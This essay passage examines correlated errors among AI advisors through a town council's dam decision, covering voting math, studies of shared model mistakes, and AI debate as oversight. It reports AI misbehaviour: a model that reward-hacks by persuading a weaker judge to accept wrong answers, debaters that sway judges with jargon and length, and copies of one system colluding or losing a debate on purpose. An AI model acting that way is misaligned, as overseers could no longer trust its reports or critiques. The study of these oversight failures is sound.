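If the three advisors always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the council might as well have asked only one of them. If they answer half the questions as if two had copied the third, and the rest independently, the majority is wrong 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of the time. Both are examples of *correlated error*, which means that the advisors are wrong on the same questions more often than independent advisors would be.

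| How the advisors' errors are related | Majority is wrong | A unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| Shared half the time | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Correlated error does the most damage when all the advisors agree, which is when relying on the council would feel safest. A unanimous answer from three independent advisors is wrong about once in 700 cases. If all three share a single draw half the time, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 17.

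Asking more advisors doesn't solve this. A hundred independent advisors would almost never produce a wrong majority, but if all hundred shared half their draws, the majority would still be wrong 5% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives a similar minimum error rate for a more general model. It also analyses 174,384 votes by 28 language models on yes-or-no questions. In that analysis, adjusting the number of votes needed for approval according to which mistakes were more harmful reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. The council could similarly change its threshold and investigate further if even one advisor says the dam is dangerous. If the three advisors shared half their draws, all three would miss a real danger 5% of the time, but at least one would raise a false alarm for about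 19% of safe dams.

In this example, the advisors can disagree only when they answer independently. The council should therefore discount agreement between the two AI systems, but if the second contradicts the first, it should take this as seriously as it would from any equally accurate expert.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a standard formula for what a group of correlated advisors is worth. If the correlation between any two advisors' errors is ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, then *n* advisors are worth

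n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. (This is exact for averages of numerical estimates and only a rough guide for votes.) When the advisors share half their draws, ρ is 0.5. Three of them are then worth 1.5 independent advisors, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 other models, which mostly answered questions with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

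Choosing models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only modestly. After adjustment for other features such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the smaller set, and 7 points more often in the larger one. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

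Flawed tests may explain some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. But flawed tests don't seem to explain most of the agreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

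Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure similarity without being misled by accuracy. Two independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so agreement at that level means nothing. An earlier measure therefore counted only the excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

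similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

If the two advisors overlapped on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They found that similarity rose with ability across 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers.

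They also found that models gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%. A judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct, so a council that asks one AI system to review another's report may get a favourable review because both systems make the same mistake.

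Studies from 2026 have measured correlations directly. The last column of the table applies the formula to a client who consults two advisors.

| Advisors and task | Correlation of errors | Two are worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| Small language models, estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Leading models from different developers, judging answers | 0.42 | 1.4 |
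| A leading model and a freely downloadable one, judging answers | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Claude and Gemini, on 62 varied tasks | 0.12 | 1.8 |

The forecasting figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), and both figures for judging answers come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). In the second study, leading models from different developers were about as correlated with one another as Google's Gemini models were (0.40).

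The last row, from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), is an exception to the general pattern. The errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in that study, were nearly unrelated, while those of eight weaker models were almost interchangeable. So strong models don't always share their mistakes, and a correlation measured on one task may not hold on another.

Models can all fail on the same questions even when their average correlation is only moderate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all got the same 16 questions wrong out of 480. This was far more than their pairwise correlations predicted, and the gap remained when the study kept only one model from each developer. Sixteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but on those questions a second opinion from any of the other models would also have been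 wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A client who took a majority vote of the 15 models would have got the right answer on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but the client would have needed to know beforehand which model that was. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the study concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That seems too generous, since at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right about 98.7% of the time.

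### Whether human experts are more independent

Human experts also share mistakes, as when doctors believed in bloodletting. What matters is whether AI systems share more of their mistakes than people do.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research that put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make two of them worth 1.5 to 1.8 independent forecasters. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. The comparison is rough because the people and the models did not forecast the same events. Errors also overlap when forecasters judge the odds correctly. If three forecasters all rightly give an event a 50% chance, they will all be off by the same amount whatever happens.

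Human professionals can differ a lot. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) built simple models of how individual judges decided criminal cases, and found that a model of one judge often predicted another's decisions poorly. Two of the judges appeared to disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. This is bad for defendants, whose treatment depends on which judge they get. But a client who can consult several advisors benefits from some variety, because different mistakes can cancel out. Engineers probably vary less than judges, since they have building codes and can sometimes test their answers.

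On this evidence, AI systems tend to be less independent of one another than human experts are, but the difference is one of degree and depends on the task.

### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

If AI advisors won't disagree by themselves, a client can assign them opposite sides. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way, hoping that a human judge could then settle questions too hard to answer alone. Two systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which was more truthful and useful. One system's gain is the other's loss.

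Chess illustrates why this might work. A novice can't tell whether a move is winning, because that depends on every possible reply. But if two perfect players play the game out from there, the novice can see who wins. Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of computational complexity. A judge limited to quick checks can normally settle only questions whose answers are quick to check (the class NP). With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle a class thought to be much larger (PSPACE), which includes many questions about who wins a game. For the dam, the council wouldn't have to follow the whole seepage analysis, only the step that the opposing system attacked.

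In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. Judging a written argument is a very different task, and early experiments with text had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about a story. Its own experiments had more success with longer debates in which debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge.

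*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two sets of experiments from 2024 that had different results. Khan and colleagues found that debate between AI systems helped judges who couldn't see the relevant text, while Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This suggests that some of the early success came from debaters quoting evidence the judge hadn't seen, which helps but doesn't require the judge to evaluate a difficult argument. The council's position resembles the second, harder case, since it has the whole report but can't follow it.

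More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, with judges who started from opposing views. In a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a conversation with a single AI system that argued for one answer made no significant difference. When groups used weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

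These gains are less impressive when compared with a coin toss. The judges started below 50% accuracy because the design gave about half of them a false belief, and after the debate they were still wrong on 42% of questions, while a coin toss would be wrong on 50%. A council would not want to base a decade's budget on judgments that are wrong that often.

AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did no better than single judges. When similar judges discussed a case as a panel, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones. The reverse was true on diverse panels.

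Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when debate helps. In their study, a strong model proposed answers to programming and logic problems, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged. In three of five combinations of models, debate made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. It had no effect in the other two. In the three where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition would worry a council that can't check what a critic says about soil.

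Further rounds of argument added nothing in these experiments, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism. Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that they did 6.3% better on average when the two advisors worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

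Debate also relies on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or kept returning to an early fact. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to show which tactics worked. It also included only debates in which the tactics had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so they might work less well when used by an average debater.

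Debate between AIs may be more useful for training them than for advising a council. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But in early trials the critic won almost every debate just by writing at length, until the researchers imposed a word limit.

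In both Kenton and colleagues' experiments and Carro and colleagues', the same model argued both sides, so the advisors had opposed interests but not independent knowledge. One advisor may point out that the other left out the blocked drain, but if training gave the model a false belief about earth dams, neither will challenge it.

### When advisors cooperate

Opposed interests protect the client only if the advisors compete. Hale and Moreno would have to approach each other, agree on terms and trust each other not to confess in order to deceive the council together. Copies of one AI system with the same hidden aim might not need to do any of this, because each could guess what the others would do, and one could lose the debate on purpose. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated with one another.

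A second AI system may fail to report a fault because it shares the first system's mistake or because it is colluding with it, and the two can look the same. The council could test for both by paying an engineer to put a few errors into the first system's report and checking whether the second system finds them. If it misses them, it is either incompetent or unwilling to criticise. If it finds them, that is good evidence of competence, but weaker evidence of honesty if the system can tell that someone planted them.

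### Choosing a more useful second advisor

A second AI system usually gives a weaker second opinion than its accuracy suggests, but the opinion is rarely worthless. Suppose the council initially thinks rebuilding is as likely to be right as wrong, and an AI system that is right 90% of the time recommends it. The table shows how confident the council should be if another advisor then agrees.

| Who agrees with the first AI system | Confidence that the dam needs rebuilding |
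|---|---|
| Nobody else asked | 90% |
| An AI system that is right 90% of the time and shares half its draws with the first | 94% |
| Moreno, if she is right 80% of the time and independent | 97% |
| An AI system that is right 90% of the time and independent | 99% |

Moreno is twice as likely to be wrong as the second AI system in this example, yet her agreement is stronger evidence because her mistakes are independent of the first system's. So a client who already has one AI opinion should sometimes prefer a less accurate advisor of a different kind. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar pattern among AI systems, where a leading model and a freely downloadable one shared very few errors. Giving such an advisor an equal vote is not always best, because a weak advisor can make the majority less accurate.

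Choosing an AI from a different developer is easy but may help little, since it made only a small difference in Kim and colleagues' data. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that panels of models from different families did worse than independent judges would have. Different training data should help more if the shared mistakes come from the data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links how often models fail together to differences in how they were made. A town council can't easily learn what data a company used, but a government that buys AI advice in bulk could demand to know, or pay for systems trained on different records of dam failures.

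A human advisor is the most likely to make different mistakes from the AI system, as long as she works independently. If Moreno reads the system's report before she forms her own view, or uses the same system to draft hers, the council may pay for a second opinion that adds little to the first. The council should send her the inspection records and soil samples, ask how she used AI, and hold back the system's report until she has written her own.
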